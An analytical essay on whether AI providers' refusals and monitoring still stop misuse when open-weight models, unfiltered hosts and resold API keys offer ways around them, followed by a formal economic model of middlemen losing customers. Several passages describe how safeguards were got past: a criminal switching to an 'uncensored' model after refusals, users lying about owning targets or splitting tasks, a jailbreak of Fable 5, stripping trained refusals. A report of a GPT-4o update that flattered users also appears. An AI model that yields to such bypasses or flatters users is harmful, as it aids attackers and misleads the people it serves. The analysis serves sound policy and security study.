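# AI providers as gatekeepers against misuse when users can run open-weight models instead

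## How people reach an AI model, and the ways around the provider

Most people use AI models that run on a company's servers. They type into an app such as ChatGPT, which sends the text to the servers and returns an answer. Because every request goes through those servers, the company can refuse some requests, watch for abuse and close accounts. This makes it a gatekeeper, a firm that controls users' access to a capability. Other models are available as files that anyone can download and run without a company monitoring their use. The spread of these models has cast doubt on gatekeeping, both as a business and as a protection against misuse.

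In a case from July 2026, an autonomous AI agent broke into systems belonging to Hugging Face, whose website is the usual place to publish downloadable models. The security team wanted to use AI to sort through a log of more than 17,000 events from the attack. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the team first tried leading commercial models, but the providers' filters blocked the work. The log was full of real attack commands, and the filters could not tell an investigator from an attacker. The team then did the job on its own machines with GLM-5.2, a downloadable model from the Chinese company Z.ai. Fortune (2026) reported that this switch drew even more attention than the news of an attack run by AI.

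A Spanish-speaking criminal did much the same. Talos, Cisco's threat-research group, recovered records of this person asking a model to find weaknesses in a Telegram Mini App, a small program that runs inside the messenger. The model resisted, and after much arguing the criminal switched to an "uncensored" model, one altered to no longer decline requests, and continued the work. In at least one case the resulting agent copied an app's whole database, with records of over 1,300 users.

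Both refusals held, but both users got the job done anyway. Hugging Face is a customer any provider would want, and its departure meant lost revenue but exposed nobody to harm. The Telegram operator's departure meant almost no lost revenue, but the app's users lost whatever protection the refusal had given them. Whether hosted providers survive as businesses once similar help is cheap elsewhere is therefore a separate question from whether their refusals still protect people. A provider could keep nearly all its customers and still lose the few it most needed to stop.

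### Weights, APIs and open-weight models

A language model stored on a disk is mostly a very long list of numbers, called weights. *Running open LLM models* (mySociety, 2025) describes a model as a big network of connections, in which each weight gives the strength of a connection. *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (Michigan Public, 2026) compares the weights to the knobs and dials of a machine. Setting the weights through training is very expensive. After that, running the model is arithmetic that any computer with enough memory and speed can do.

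The provider of a hosted model keeps the weights on its own servers, and users reach the model through an app or an API (application programming interface), a channel through which one program sends requests to another. A firm can therefore put a chatbot on its travel site without having the weights. It uses an API key, a long password that identifies its account, and pays for the text it sends and receives, counted in word fragments called tokens.

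An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can "download, run, and modify", in the words of the UK's AI Security Institute. Such a model is not necessarily open-source, though the weights are what matter for misuse. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) point out in *Beyond the Binary* that many developers publish the weights but withhold the training data or the full code, so outsiders can alter the model but could not rebuild it from scratch.

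A model can be both hosted and open-weight, though people often treat the two as opposites. Z.ai, for example, publishes the weights of GLM-5.2 and also sells hosted access to it. Providers can control all access to a model only when it is hosted and its weights are private, because every request then has to go through a server controlled by the developer or a partner it has chosen.

*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK institute AISI, describes the safeguards a developer loses by publishing a model's weights. Monitoring use, automatically screening requests and banning users all require control over access, so a developer cannot do them for copies on other people's machines. The model's training to refuse some requests remains in the published weights, but someone who has them can often remove it easily. The developer also cannot recall the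 weights after release. Licence terms are a weak substitute for these controls. Özcan and colleagues cite allegations that Meta's open-weight models were used for Chinese military purposes, which the licence expressly forbade.

Legitimate users want such models for these same properties. AISI notes that users don't have to send data back to the developer, and that nobody can change or withdraw the model while people are using it. mySociety, a British civic-technology charity, uses an adapted version of Meta's Llama to flag immigration correspondence on WhatDoTheyKnow, its freedom-of-information site. Hugging Face considered it a benefit that no stolen credentials had left its premises.

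### The firms between developer and user

Other parties usually stand between a user and the people who trained the model. *Identifying the Supply Chain of AI for Trustworthiness and Risk Management* (2025) distinguishes model creators, model hosts (which make a model available, for instance through an API) and model users. For open-weight models, Partnership on AI (2024), a non-profit that writes guidance for the industry, adds the hubs that store the model files, the people who adapt the models and the developers who build them into products. The table follows the full path.

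| Link | What it supplies | How it could refuse |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Trains the model | Keeps the weights private; trains the model to decline; screens requests and closes accounts on its own service |
| Cloud or third-party host | Runs the model on its servers and sells access | Screens requests, keeps logs, cuts off a customer; declines to carry a model |
| Model hub | Stores model files for download | Removes a file or limits who may have it |
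| Repackager or local-running tool | Shrinks the files to fit ordinary computers; fetches and runs them | Leaves a model out of its catalogue |
| App maker | Builds the product the user sees | Adds its own filter; closes accounts |
| App store | Delivers apps to phones and computers | Rejects or removes an app |

No single request passes through all of these. Someone using ChatGPT on a phone gets the app from an app store once and from then on deals with OpenAI, which develops the model, hosts it and makes the app. In *Mapping the AI Supply Chain*, Cen, Gailmard and colleagues (2026) used over 13,000 public documents to trace relationships among about 9,700 organisations. They found that organisations often fill more than one role, and they prefer the term "network" to "chain". A cloud company, for example, may train its own models, rent machines to a rival developer and sell that rival's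 models to its own customers.

The links also differ in when they can act. A host handles every request and could refuse one even after allowing all the earlier ones. A hub or an app store decides once, at the download, and never learns what the user later asks the model. Even participants that handle requests can generally see and control only the components they manage themselves, as *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects* (2026) observes. An app maker may know its customer but nothing about the developer's filters, while the developer sees text from the app maker's account but doesn't know who typed it. Partnership on AI complains that discussion of safety usually focuses on the developer and overlooks hosts, adapters and app makers, who can also prevent harm.

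Downloaded models also reach users through intermediaries, and there are fewer of these than one might expect. *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026), by the security firm 10a Labs, traced models whose trained refusals somebody had deliberately removed. It found 3,471 originals on Hugging Face between January 2024 and March 2026, and 8,164 copies repackaged in compressed formats suited to home computers. Over a thousand accounts produced originals, but three accounts made 52% of the copies. Of 1,643 applications built to use such models, 43% had instructions that mentioned Ollama, a tool that fetches and runs a model with one command, and 14% had instructions that mentioned a direct download from Hugging Face. An AI system did the sorting and nobody checked a sample by hand, so the exact counts deserve some caution, but the concentration is marked enough that a fair amount of error would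 not change the overall pattern.

### Three bypass routes

In November 2026 Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks. It attributed attackers' falling costs largely to ready-made hacking software "combined with cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers" (quoted in Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). Open models and illegal resellers leave very different people able to refuse an attacker.

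Local running means running a model on hardware the user owns or controls. The user must first get the model file from a hub or some other source. After that, the machine does not need the internet, and local running is the only bypass in which no host, developer, hub or other middleman is involved when the model is used. Noam Schwartz, who heads the AI security company Alice, told Michigan Public that a laptop costing about $400 is enough to do it. That holds for small models, but Hugging Face needed company infrastructure to run GLM-5.2.

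A user without the hardware or patience to run a model can go to a third-party host that does not filter. Venice.ai is the most developed commercial example that 10a Labs found. It offers 144 models through one API, including mainstream ones such as GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. It also sells models it openly advertises as uncensored, one of them at $0.20 per million input tokens, and it commissioned another from a well-known maker of such models. Such a host has the same technical powers as the original provider and could log requests, screen them and close accounts. Ansari (2026) argues in *Beyond Training* that altering a model removes the safeguards inside it, while controls that a platform places around it can persist. An unfiltered host is unwilling to use such controls, but pressure from a court or a supplier can change that in a way that it cannot change a file on a private disk.

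The remaining route is to reach the original provider's models through resellers, who pool many accounts or API keys and sell access at a discount. Willison (2026), summarising an investigation by Matt Lenhard, says this access comes from free trials, unprotected customer-support bots, and sometimes stolen credit cards. ITPro's *Cyber criminals are selling discount AI tokens on underground forums* describes one service, Poison Claude, that exploited the $100 in free credit Amazon gives new accounts on its model-hosting service to sell access to several of Anthropic's Claude models. Other sellers offer API keys and session tokens (the small files that keep a user logged in) that malicious software has stolen from infected computers. Okta, an identity-security company, studied this trade. The account owner gets the bill, and *Inside the underground market for AI access* (Kirk, 2026) mentions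 one of $25,000 and another of nearly $1 million.

The reseller's customer uses the real hosted model, which still runs on a server that the developer or its cloud partner controls. The model's trained refusals therefore still apply, and so does any filter that reads the text of a request. But safeguards that depend on knowing who is asking stop working. A ban affects either a pooled account, which the reseller replaces, or the victim of the theft. Limits by country fail too; Okta's researchers told ITPro it was "highly probable" that users in China were getting around regional restrictions in this way.

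Ansari's survey rates twenty ways of monitoring, verifying or enforcing rules on a model while people use it, and finds that fifteen are based on technology a major provider already has in production. It considers them ready only where the host cooperates and the user has low to medium ability, and it counts models on private machines as a gap in coverage.

Tricking a hosted model is a separate category. The user stays on the provider's servers and gets past the safeguard by lying or by splitting a task into innocent-looking pieces. This is common. Talos found that most of the offenders in its records did it with something as simple as claiming to own the target system. Someone who succeeds this way has no reason to go elsewhere, and to that extent the Telegram case is less usual.

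### Two kinds of disintermediation

Economists call it disintermediation when customers stop using a middleman. The term dates from the 1960s, when savers took money out of banks and bought securities themselves. It covers two rather different things, and the ways around an AI provider are not all examples of the same one.

Direct dealing happens when a buyer and a seller meet through a platform and then do business without it. Xie and Zhu (2023), in *Platform Leakage*, give the example of Uber and Lyft drivers who ask passengers to cancel the trip in the app and pay them in person, which saves the commission. They also cite a Harvard business case on a freelance marketplace where about 90% of the transactions that began on the site moved off it. In Hagiu and Wright's *Marketplace Leakage* (2024), a theoretical model of the problem, buyers differ in how inconvenient they find it to purchase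 directly, so some leave and others stay. The platform survives but loses part of its trade, and this loss is the leakage.

Self-production happens when customers make a product themselves instead of buying it. In *Flattening Supply Chains*, Ali, Immorlica and colleagues (2025) study a creator who uses a technology to make content and sells it to an audience that can get the same technology. If the technology becomes cheap and easy enough to use, people make their own content and the creator has no customers left. In their leading example, the technology is generative AI and the creator, or middleman, is an artist or writer. The idea can be extended to AI providers by treating the hosted provider as the middleman and an open-weight model, plus a computer to run it on, as the technology within the customer's reach.

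Running a model locally is self-production in this sense. Hugging Face produced for itself an analysis it had first tried to buy. The comparison is only partial, because Hugging Face did not train GLM-5.2. Z.ai had paid for the training and given the model away, so the user had to supply only the machines and the skilled labour.

The unfiltered host fits neither pattern exactly, because the user still buys the service, but from a different seller. It is closer to direct dealing, since its customers leave the original provider to escape refusals and monitoring, much as Uber passengers leave the app to escape a commission. In both cases, the people who leave are those who mind these things more than the effort of avoiding them.

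Resold access looks even more like the ride paid for in cash, because the customer gets the same service as before without the platform's rules. But the reseller adds a middleman instead of removing one, and the activity stays on the platform. Uber has no record of the cash ride, while the reseller's customer still sends every word, under somebody else's name, to servers that the developer or its cloud partner runs.

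## What a hosted provider does to stop misuse

A hosted provider has several chances to stop misuse, from when a request arrives until weeks after the answer has gone out. Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, calls its approach "defense in depth" in *Redeploying Fable 5*, published in mid-2026 after the US government had forced it to switch off a new model, Claude Fable 5. Every safeguard fails sometimes, so Anthropic uses several at once and expects few abusers to get past them all.

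### The safeguards a request meets

One safeguard is training the model to refuse certain requests. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI models, calls this a model-level safeguard, as distinct from the system-level safeguards a provider puts around the model. Whether a model refuses depends heavily on how the user words the request. In the tests for CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), the model refused most of 30 openly malicious hacking requests, but it never refused when given ten tasks that involved building working attacks on known software flaws and stated no bad purpose.

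The provider also runs classifiers on its servers. These smaller AI systems check requests and answers during the conversation and can block them. When a classifier blocks a request to Fable 5, the user gets a notice and the request goes to an older model, Opus 4.8.

Some misuse only becomes visible across many requests, so providers also monitor accounts. In February 2026, OpenAI described a user linked to Chinese law enforcement who had asked ChatGPT to help plan an online campaign to discredit Japan's prime minister. ChatGPT refused, but the user had also asked it to edit status reports on other covert operations, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Refused to Help Chinese Influence Operations* (2026). OpenAI inferred from these reports that there was a large and sustained effort to suppress dissent.

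The provider can then close the account and tell others what it found. OpenAI reports child sexual abuse material to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC), an American body that reviews such reports and sends them to the police. It shares security findings with other companies. In June 2025 OpenAI banned accounts whose owner had used its models to develop malware known as ScopeCreep, and partner companies took down the online repository involved. According to CISO2CISO, a security news site, OpenAI said the attacker's use of AI to work faster had "paradoxically" helped the company catch the scheme early.

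When a safeguard fails, the provider can repair it or withdraw the model. Anthropic did both within weeks of releasing Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. Amazon researchers had found a prompting technique that bypassed the model's safeguards, and used it to get the model to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code to exploit one. On 12 June the US government barred all foreign nationals from using the model. Anthropic could not check nationality in real time, so it cut off every customer that day. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), it objected that such a narrow finding did not justify a recall. It then trained a new classifier, which blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. The government lifted its order on 30 June, and the model was back worldwide a day later (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week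 government standoff*).

A developer that hosts its model can withdraw a faulty update, which it cannot do once it has published the weights. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) compares two releases by OpenAI. In April 2025, the company restored an earlier version of its hosted model GPT-4o after outside testers found that an update flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. It cannot do this with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model with over three million downloads a month.

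| Safeguard | Needs control of the server? | What remains on a downloaded copy |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal trained into the model | No | The refusals, unless the user removes them |
| Classifiers on requests and answers | Yes | A filter only if the user chooses to run one |
| Monitoring of accounts | Yes | Nothing |
| Bans | Yes | Nothing |
| Reports to police or child-protection bodies | Yes, to find the material | Reports by anyone else who comes across it |
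| Shared threat intelligence | Yes, to gather it | Warnings based on what others have seen |
| Repair of safeguards | Yes | The old flaw, even if the developer publishes a better version |
| Withdrawal of the model | Yes | A working model |

The developer's server-side safeguards don't apply to a downloaded copy. The developer can publish a filter alongside the model, but Casper and colleagues note that anyone running the model can trivially disable the filter. Users can also remove trained refusals, so CAISI treats its GLM-5.2 results as a minimum estimate of how easily people could misuse the model.

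### What the enforcement figures count

Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts in the first half of 2026, almost eight times as many as in the previous six months (Anthropic, 2026). Misuse probably did not grow that fast. The figure includes people who broke the ordinary terms of service or connected from a country Anthropic does not serve. A year earlier, Anthropic (2025) had described bans only as a penalty for breaking its usage policy, which lists what customers may not do with its models. The additional grounds were in place by January 2026, when the company published figures for the second half of 2025 (Anthropic, 2026).

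| Period | Accounts banned | Appeals | Bans overturned | Child-abuse reports to NCMEC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January–June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | 1,000 | 613 |
| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 5,005 |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 15,079 |

The total number of banned accounts also fell, from 1.1 million in the second half of 2024 to 690,000 in the next six months (Anthropic, 2025), but this does not show that a third of Anthropic's abusers stopped trying to misuse its models.

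Part of the rise in child-abuse reports came from better detection. In early 2025 Anthropic relied on hash-matching, which compares each uploaded file's digital fingerprint with those of known abuse images. Later that year it added classifiers, which can also recognise images nobody has catalogued. But in the first half of 2026, 12,614 of the reports still came from hash-matching and 2,018 from the classifier for new images. More users, more uploads or wider scanning could explain the rest of the rise, and the published totals do not separate them. Anthropic also switched from counting pieces of content in 2025 to counting reports in 2026.

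OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page gives a much larger number for the first half of 2026, 126,597 reports to NCMEC. ChatGPT has far more users than Claude, so the eightfold difference doesn't mean its users are eight times as dangerous. OpenAI explains in its notes on the 2025 figures that it may file several reports about the same user or image, and that the total includes follow-up reports, so the number of reports isn't a count of offenders.

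Serious attackers make up only a tiny part of these totals. Anthropic analysed 832 accounts it had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. According to AI Brief's *Anthropic maps AI-enabled cyber abuse across 832 banned accounts* (2026), 560 of them had used AI to write malware, and 54 had used it to move further into networks they had already broken into. Even if Anthropic left out many cases, those 54 accounts probably mattered more than most of the millions of others.

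OpenAI also reports whole operations that it has disrupted. On 8 October 2026, it announced in *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* that it had banned two groups of accounts. One belonged to Russians who ran a fake research centre in Latin America, mainly to damage Ukraine's reputation there. OpenAI rated this a Category 5 operation, the first it had disrupted at that level, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026). Yet the operators had used ChatGPT mostly to write reports to a superior. They also produced fake leaked documents, and some of their claims spread far enough to draw official denials. Much of the centre's published research came from local employees who apparently did not know whom they worked for. The bans took away a useful writing tool from the operators, but OpenAI could not close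 the centre.

The other group was Iranian and used seven invented journalists to place articles about the conflict between the United States and Iran. OpenAI found nearly 100 of these articles in about a dozen outlets, the earliest from July 2025 and the latest from October 2026 (Antoniuk, 2026, *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*). The campaign had therefore been publishing articles for well over a year when OpenAI announced the bans. The same operators used ChatGPT to write batches of social media comments, but hardly anyone read them, so stopping the comments prevented very little.

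A count of bans or disrupted operations measures what a provider did, not how much harm it prevented. Estimating that harm would also require knowing how much abuse the provider missed, how much damage the banned users would have done, and what they did next. The provider can no longer see what they do after it closes their accounts, though some come back. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes an influence operation, probably Russian, that returned and was now using ChatGPT to write video prompts, apparently for other AI models.

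The counts can also understate what monitoring achieves. Huo (2026) reported in *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* that the Russians' reports to their superior revealed information about campaigns not previously linked to Russia. OpenAI gave the authorities information about both operations. If the Russians had written those reports with a model on their own machines, OpenAI would have had no information from them to pass on.

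### Kraakman's conditions for a gatekeeper

In *Gatekeepers*, the legal scholar Reinier Kraakman (1986) worked out when it makes sense to enforce rules through third parties. He focused on liability for private parties who can disrupt misconduct by withholding their cooperation, such as the lawyers and accountants a fraudulent company depends on. Zittrain (2006), in *A History of Online Gatekeeping*, sets out Kraakman's four conditions and applies them to the internet. The misconduct must be serious, and practicable penalties must be unable to deter it. Gatekeepers must lack adequate incentives of their own to prevent it. They must be able and willing to prevent it reliably, whatever alternatives the wrongdoers have. And legal rules must be able to get them to detect it at reasonable cost.

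Many people who misuse AI are beyond the reach of penalties. OpenAI does not allow access from Russia, so the operators of the fake research centre connected through VPNs, services that hide a user's location. Courts in Argentina and the United States are unlikely to reach them. Spier (2023) analyses the same problem in a mathematical model of a platform that connects users with firms, some of them harmful. If the harmful firms can pay for the damage they do, making them liable keeps them away, and the platform need not be liable. If they cannot pay, making the platform liable gives it a reason to raise its price, which deters harmful firms, and to spend money on finding and removing them. Full liability may still be too much, because a platform that bore the whole cost could spend too much on detection.

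Providers' incentives are harder to judge. In Spier's model the victims are users of the platform, but the people harmed by AI misuse often have no dealings with the provider. The users whose records leaked from the Telegram app, for example, could not punish an AI company by cancelling a subscription. Providers also earn revenue from abusers, who pay for their tokens. Spier and Van Loo (2025) argue that platforms in general have financial reasons to allow bad actors, and that market incentives are not enough to protect the public.

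The large AI companies nevertheless do a good deal voluntarily to prevent misuse. In the month before Fable 5 came out, Anthropic moved staff from other teams to double the number of researchers and engineers working on its safeguards. Concern for reputation and fear of governments probably explain some of this effort. But a host such as Venice.ai attracts customers by refusing fewer requests. Private incentives to prevent misuse may be adequate at one company and absent at another, and people who want to misuse a model can choose which company to use.

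Users' ability to run open-weight models instead is the main difficulty, because Kraakman requires gatekeepers to stop misconduct "regardless of the preferences and market alternatives of wrongdoers". Accountants come fairly close to meeting this requirement, because a company that wants to sell shares to the public generally needs an outside auditor to sign its accounts. The company can look for a more lenient auditor, but it cannot sign for itself. Someone who wants a phishing email or malware needs only the text or code, and can use it no matter which model wrote it.

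Users who stay with a hosted provider can also trick its model, and Anthropic suspects that no provider can currently make one perfectly resistant to such "jailbreaks". Providers can still make jailbreaks narrow or difficult to develop. By the end of June 2026 nobody had found a universal jailbreak for Fable 5, meaning one that unlocks a wide range of harmful behaviour. This hinders abusers who need Fable 5, but not those who can use another model. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) notes that attackers may use different models at different stages of an operation. For example, the technique that led to Fable 5's withdrawal got it to find vulnerabilities that less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, also found when Anthropic tested them. The repair closed a gap in Fable 5, but anyone who wanted that help could still get it from other models.

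A provider can therefore meet this condition for some tasks and not for others. Anthropic's proposed scale for rating jailbreaks takes this into account. One of its four criteria is "capability gain", or how far a jailbreak takes the user beyond existing tools, and a jailbreak scores low if weaker models could already do the same. The same reasoning applies to refusals, which protect people most when the model can do something that no available alternative can. (Anthropic gave Mythos 5, a version of the same model with fewer safeguards, only to selected organisations.) Refusals protect people less once open-weight models catch up, and AISI describes the time before then as a chance for defenders to prepare.

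Something similar happened with file-sharing. In 2005 the US Supreme Court ruled against Grokster, a company whose software people used to copy music and films. Zittrain observed that the ruling had no practical effect on the spread of such software, because the newest networks no longer relied on a central service that anyone could sue or shut down. He expected pressure to shift to the programmers, who might have to write software that they could recall or alter after users had installed it. The nearest equivalent for AI is research on tamper-resistant safeguards for open-weight models. Casper and colleagues think a user with enough data and persistence can undo any of these safeguards, so the methods can at most make removing them laborious.

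### What it costs to detect misuse

Automation makes it affordable to check every request, and Spier and Van Loo cite automated monitoring as a reason platforms could bear more liability than they do under current law. But Kraakman also considered the burden gatekeeping puts on innocent people. That burden is considerable in AI, partly because the provider has to judge people it barely knows. Kraakman distinguished between whistleblowers, who alert the authorities; bouncers, who turn away anyone who is obviously suspect; and chaperones, who know their clients well enough to supervise them closely. AI providers play all three roles to some extent. They see far more of what a customer writes than an accountant would, but they often don't know who the customer is or what the work is for.

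Anthropic handles this uncertainty by setting its classifiers to block many requests that it knows are probably harmless, which it calls a "safety margin". It made the margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model, and many users complained. The repair in June made the problem worse, because the new classifier flags harmless requests more often during ordinary programming. Hugging Face's investigators ran into the same kind of filter. Anthropic also bans some users by mistake. In the first half of 2026 it reversed about 10% of appealed bans, up from about 3% in the previous half-year. Only about 3.5% of banned users appealed, so nobody knows how many of the others had a good case.

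A narrower margin would spare these people but let more abuse through, and the provider would have to keep records to find it afterwards. Anthropic requires 30 days' retention of customer data for Fable 5 so that it can investigate jailbreaks, and admits that this has "real costs for us with customers". The rule covers everyone who uses the model, including the vast majority who have done nothing wrong. Governments can also request stored data. In the first half of 2026 OpenAI counted 146 government requests for the content of users' data, 620 for other account information and 28 in emergencies. These are small numbers for a service of its size, but a hospital or law firm may not want its files on someone else's server at all. It can run an open-weight model on its own machines instead, which leaves no record with a provider, but someone planning a fraud can do the same.

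## When cheaper production drives a middleman out: a formal model

If every customer ran an open-weight model instead, a hosted provider might go out of business. Ali and colleagues work out when a middleman loses all its customers to self-production. In their model, the middleman survives only when production is neither very cheap nor very expensive. The result does not apply to AI providers without changes, but working through it shows which costs and prices matter.

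### The players and their choices

The middleman is a creator who makes content for an audience. At least two competing suppliers sell a technology for making such content, and anyone can buy it. Each of C identical consumers either pays the creator a fee α or uses the technology to make content themselves.

Content of quality w is worth w to a consumer and costs ν·g(w) to make. The function g rises more steeply as quality increases, so each further improvement costs more than the last. The number ν (nu) scales all costs, so halving it halves the cost of making content of any quality. In the model, technological progress is a fall in ν.

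ν is the cost of whichever method is cheaper, using the technology or working entirely by hand. The cost of using the technology is the cost of operating it plus the cost of the human work that remains, so free computing would not bring ν to zero if users still had to spend hours getting a good result.

The suppliers move first and set their prices, which competition pushes down to cost. The creator then chooses a quality, and the consumers decide last. Quality is the creator's only real decision, because the distribution platform or the wider market sets the fee, which can be money or the nuisance of watching advertisements. The creator pays the production cost once, no matter how many people consume the content.

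### The exit condition

It is easiest to start with the consumers. Someone who makes content at home picks the quality with the largest surplus of benefit over cost. Call that surplus V:

V = max(w − ν·g(w))

Someone who buys from the creator gets w − α. Consumers therefore buy only if the creator's quality is at least α + V, enough to make up for both the fee and the surplus they give up. The creator has no reason to offer more than this, because better content would cost more and bring in no extra money. Producing it costs ν·g(α + V), and the fees come to αC. The creator leaves the market when

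ν·g(α + V) > αC

The number of consumers appears only on the right-hand side. Doubling the audience doubles the creator's income but doesn't change the quality each consumer demands or the cost of producing it. Scale therefore protects a middleman, since a consumer producing at home has to bear the whole production cost for an audience of one.

### A worked example

Suppose g(w) = w², the fee is 1 and there are 10 consumers. A consumer at home maximises w − νw². The slope of this expression, 1 − 2νw, is zero at w = 1/(2ν), which leaves a surplus of V = 1/(4ν). The creator has to offer quality 1 + 1/(4ν), and producing it costs

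ν(1 + 1/(4ν))² = ν + 1/2 + 1/(16ν)

Ten fees bring in 10, so the creator survives if ν + 1/(16ν) ≤ 9.5. Multiplying by 16ν and rearranging gives

16ν² − 152ν + 1 ≤ 0

The two solutions of the corresponding equation are ν = (152 ± √23,040)/32, or about 0.0066 and 9.49. The creator stays in business when ν is between these values. The units are arbitrary, so neither number is a price in dollars, but their ratio is meaningful. Once production costs are low enough for the creator to make a living, they can fall by a further factor of more than 1,400 before they become too low for the creator to stay in business.

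| ν | Quality a consumer would make | Consumer's surplus from making it | Quality the creator must offer | Creator's production cost | Creator's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.05 | 0.025 | 1.025 | 10.51 | Exits |
| 5 | 0.1 | 0.05 | 1.05 | 5.51 | 4.49 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 1.25 | 1.56 | 8.44 |
| 0.25 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 9 |
| 0.01 | 50 | 25 | 26 | 6.76 | 3.24 |
| 0.005 | 100 | 50 | 51 | 13.01 | Exits |

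When ν is 10, nobody would pay a fee of 1 for content worth less than 1, and ten fees do not cover the cost of anything better. As progress lowers ν, the creator's profit rises to a peak of 9 at ν = 0.25, where making the content costs one consumer's fee and the creator keeps the other nine. Further progress helps the consumers' alternative more than it helps the creator.

When production is very cheap, consumers leave the middleman because they want to spend much more on quality than a fixed fee can fund, not because they want to save money. When ν is 0.005, each consumer would spend 50 to make content of quality 100. The creator's entire income is 10, from ten fees of 1, which is too little to make content good enough to compete.

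With 100 consumers instead of 10, the lower threshold falls from 0.0066 to about 0.0006 and the upper one rises to about 99.5. Ali and colleagues prove that adding consumers widens the range between the thresholds in this way for a broad class of cost functions.

If costs rise exponentially with quality, as with g(w) = w^β·e^w (where β is a constant above 1), a creator with a large enough audience survives however far ν falls. Extra quality is then so expensive that even a large drop in ν adds little of it, and consumers who produce at home never spend more than a limited amount. Whether cheaper production drives the creator out therefore depends on how quickly the cost of further improvements rises, which is hard to know for AI.

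A monopoly supplier changes the example very little. It charges more than its costs, and the range in which the creator survives shifts to slightly lower costs, about 0.0064 to 9.43 if no human work is needed. For some costs near the lower end, the supplier holds its price down so that consumers keep producing for themselves, because it can earn more from ten separate users of its technology than from one creator who serves them all.

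### The cost of serving each customer

So far, the model has assumed that the creator can serve another consumer at no extra cost, as with a video or a song. Ali and colleagues also consider a graphic designer who adapts standard wedding invitations for each couple. Serving each customer now costs γ·ν·g(w), a fraction γ (gamma) of the original production cost. A consumer who produces the design at home pays for production and one serving, or (1 + γ)·ν·g(w). A creator with C customers pays for production once and for C servings, or (1 + γC)·ν·g(w).

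Let γ be 0.5 in the same example. The consumer's best surplus is now the maximum of w − 1.5νw², which is 1/(6ν), and the creator has to offer quality 1 + 1/(6ν). With ten consumers, 1 + γC is 6, so the creator's cost is

6ν(1 + 1/(6ν))² = 6ν + 2 + 1/(6ν)

The middleman can survive only if 6ν + 1/(6ν) ≤ 8. So 6ν must lie between 4 − √15 and 4 + √15, and ν between about 0.021 and 1.31. Costs can now fall only about 62-fold between the middleman's entry and exit, rather than 1,400-fold.

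The ten customers provide as much protection as 2.5 customers would if serving them were free. Ali and colleagues call this the "effective" number of consumers and calculate it as C(1 + γ)/(1 + γC). It can never exceed (1 + γ)/γ, which is 3 here, because adding customers spreads the production cost over more people but does not reduce the cost of serving each one. Even with unlimited customers, the lower threshold would fall only from 0.021 to 0.017.

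AI companies have serving costs of this kind. In *From Tokens to Credits to Outcomes*, Gupta (2026) contrasts AI companies with traditional software firms, for which one more user cost almost nothing. Running a model takes computing power for every request, and some customers use orders of magnitude more than others. Scale therefore protects a hosted provider with a billion users less than its audience size suggests, unless the provider can also run the model more cheaply than its users could.

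### Who gains from the middleman

The creator offers just enough quality to stop consumers from leaving, so they get the same surplus, V, whether or not the creator exists. When ν is 0.25, ten consumers making their own content would have a surplus of 1 each, or 10 in total. With the creator, they still have 10, and total welfare rises to 19 because the creator makes a profit of 9. The suppliers gain nothing because competition has already brought their profits to zero.

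Consumers are therefore no worse off if the creator disappears, but society loses the saving from producing once for everybody. Even when the creator is present, most of this saving goes unused. When ν is 0.25, a planner maximizing total welfare would choose quality 20, because ten people would enjoy each improvement, and welfare would reach 100. The creator stops at quality 2 because consumers would not pay any more for 20. The creator's choice matches the planner's at only one cost level, which is 4.75 in this example. At higher costs the creator chooses higher quality than the planner would, and at lower costs the creator chooses lower quality.

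The creator can also supply lower quality than consumers would make for themselves, and in the example this happens whenever ν is below 0.25. Just before the creator leaves at the lower threshold, consumers get content of quality 39. Quality jumps to 76 once they make their own, but their surplus stays at 38 because each now spends about 38 on production instead of a fee of 1.

Research on physical goods suggests that consumers may not always be indifferent. *Cutting Out the Middleman*, which uses data on consumer goods imported into Nigeria, finds that shorter chains of traders can help or harm consumers. VoxDev's summary of the research, *Cutting out the middleman*, describes what would happen if a few clothing retailers could buy more directly from producers in China. Shoppers in Lagos would typically gain, but those in small, remote markets would often lose, because smaller shops would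 close and the lack of choice would outweigh the lower costs.

Tsai (2025), in *When Cutting Out the Middleman Backfires*, models a similar effect among wholesalers and tests it on Turkish data. As direct trade becomes easier, the weaker wholesalers close and the survivors raise their markups, which cancels part of the benefit. Neither effect can occur in a model with one middleman and a fixed fee. Both could matter to people who cannot run an AI model themselves, if bypass left them with fewer hosted providers.

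### Why the fee matters so much

The whole result changes if the fee rises in proportion to quality. Let α now be a share of the content's value, between 0 and 1, so that a consumer pays α·w. With g(w) = w² and no serving cost, a consumer who buys keeps (1 − α)w and would get 1/(4ν) at home. The creator has to offer at least

w = 1/(4ν(1 − α))

Fees from C consumers come to αwC and production costs νw², so the creator can afford at most

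w = αC/ν

Both expressions have ν in the denominator. When one compares them, it cancels, and the creator survives if

α(1 − α) ≥ 1/(4C)

With ten consumers, any fee between about 2.6% and 97.4% of the content's value is enough, however much production costs. Cheaper technology still raises the quality of what consumers could make at home, but it now also raises the creator's income, because better content earns a higher fee. Ali and colleagues prove this for all cost functions of the form w^β with β above 1.

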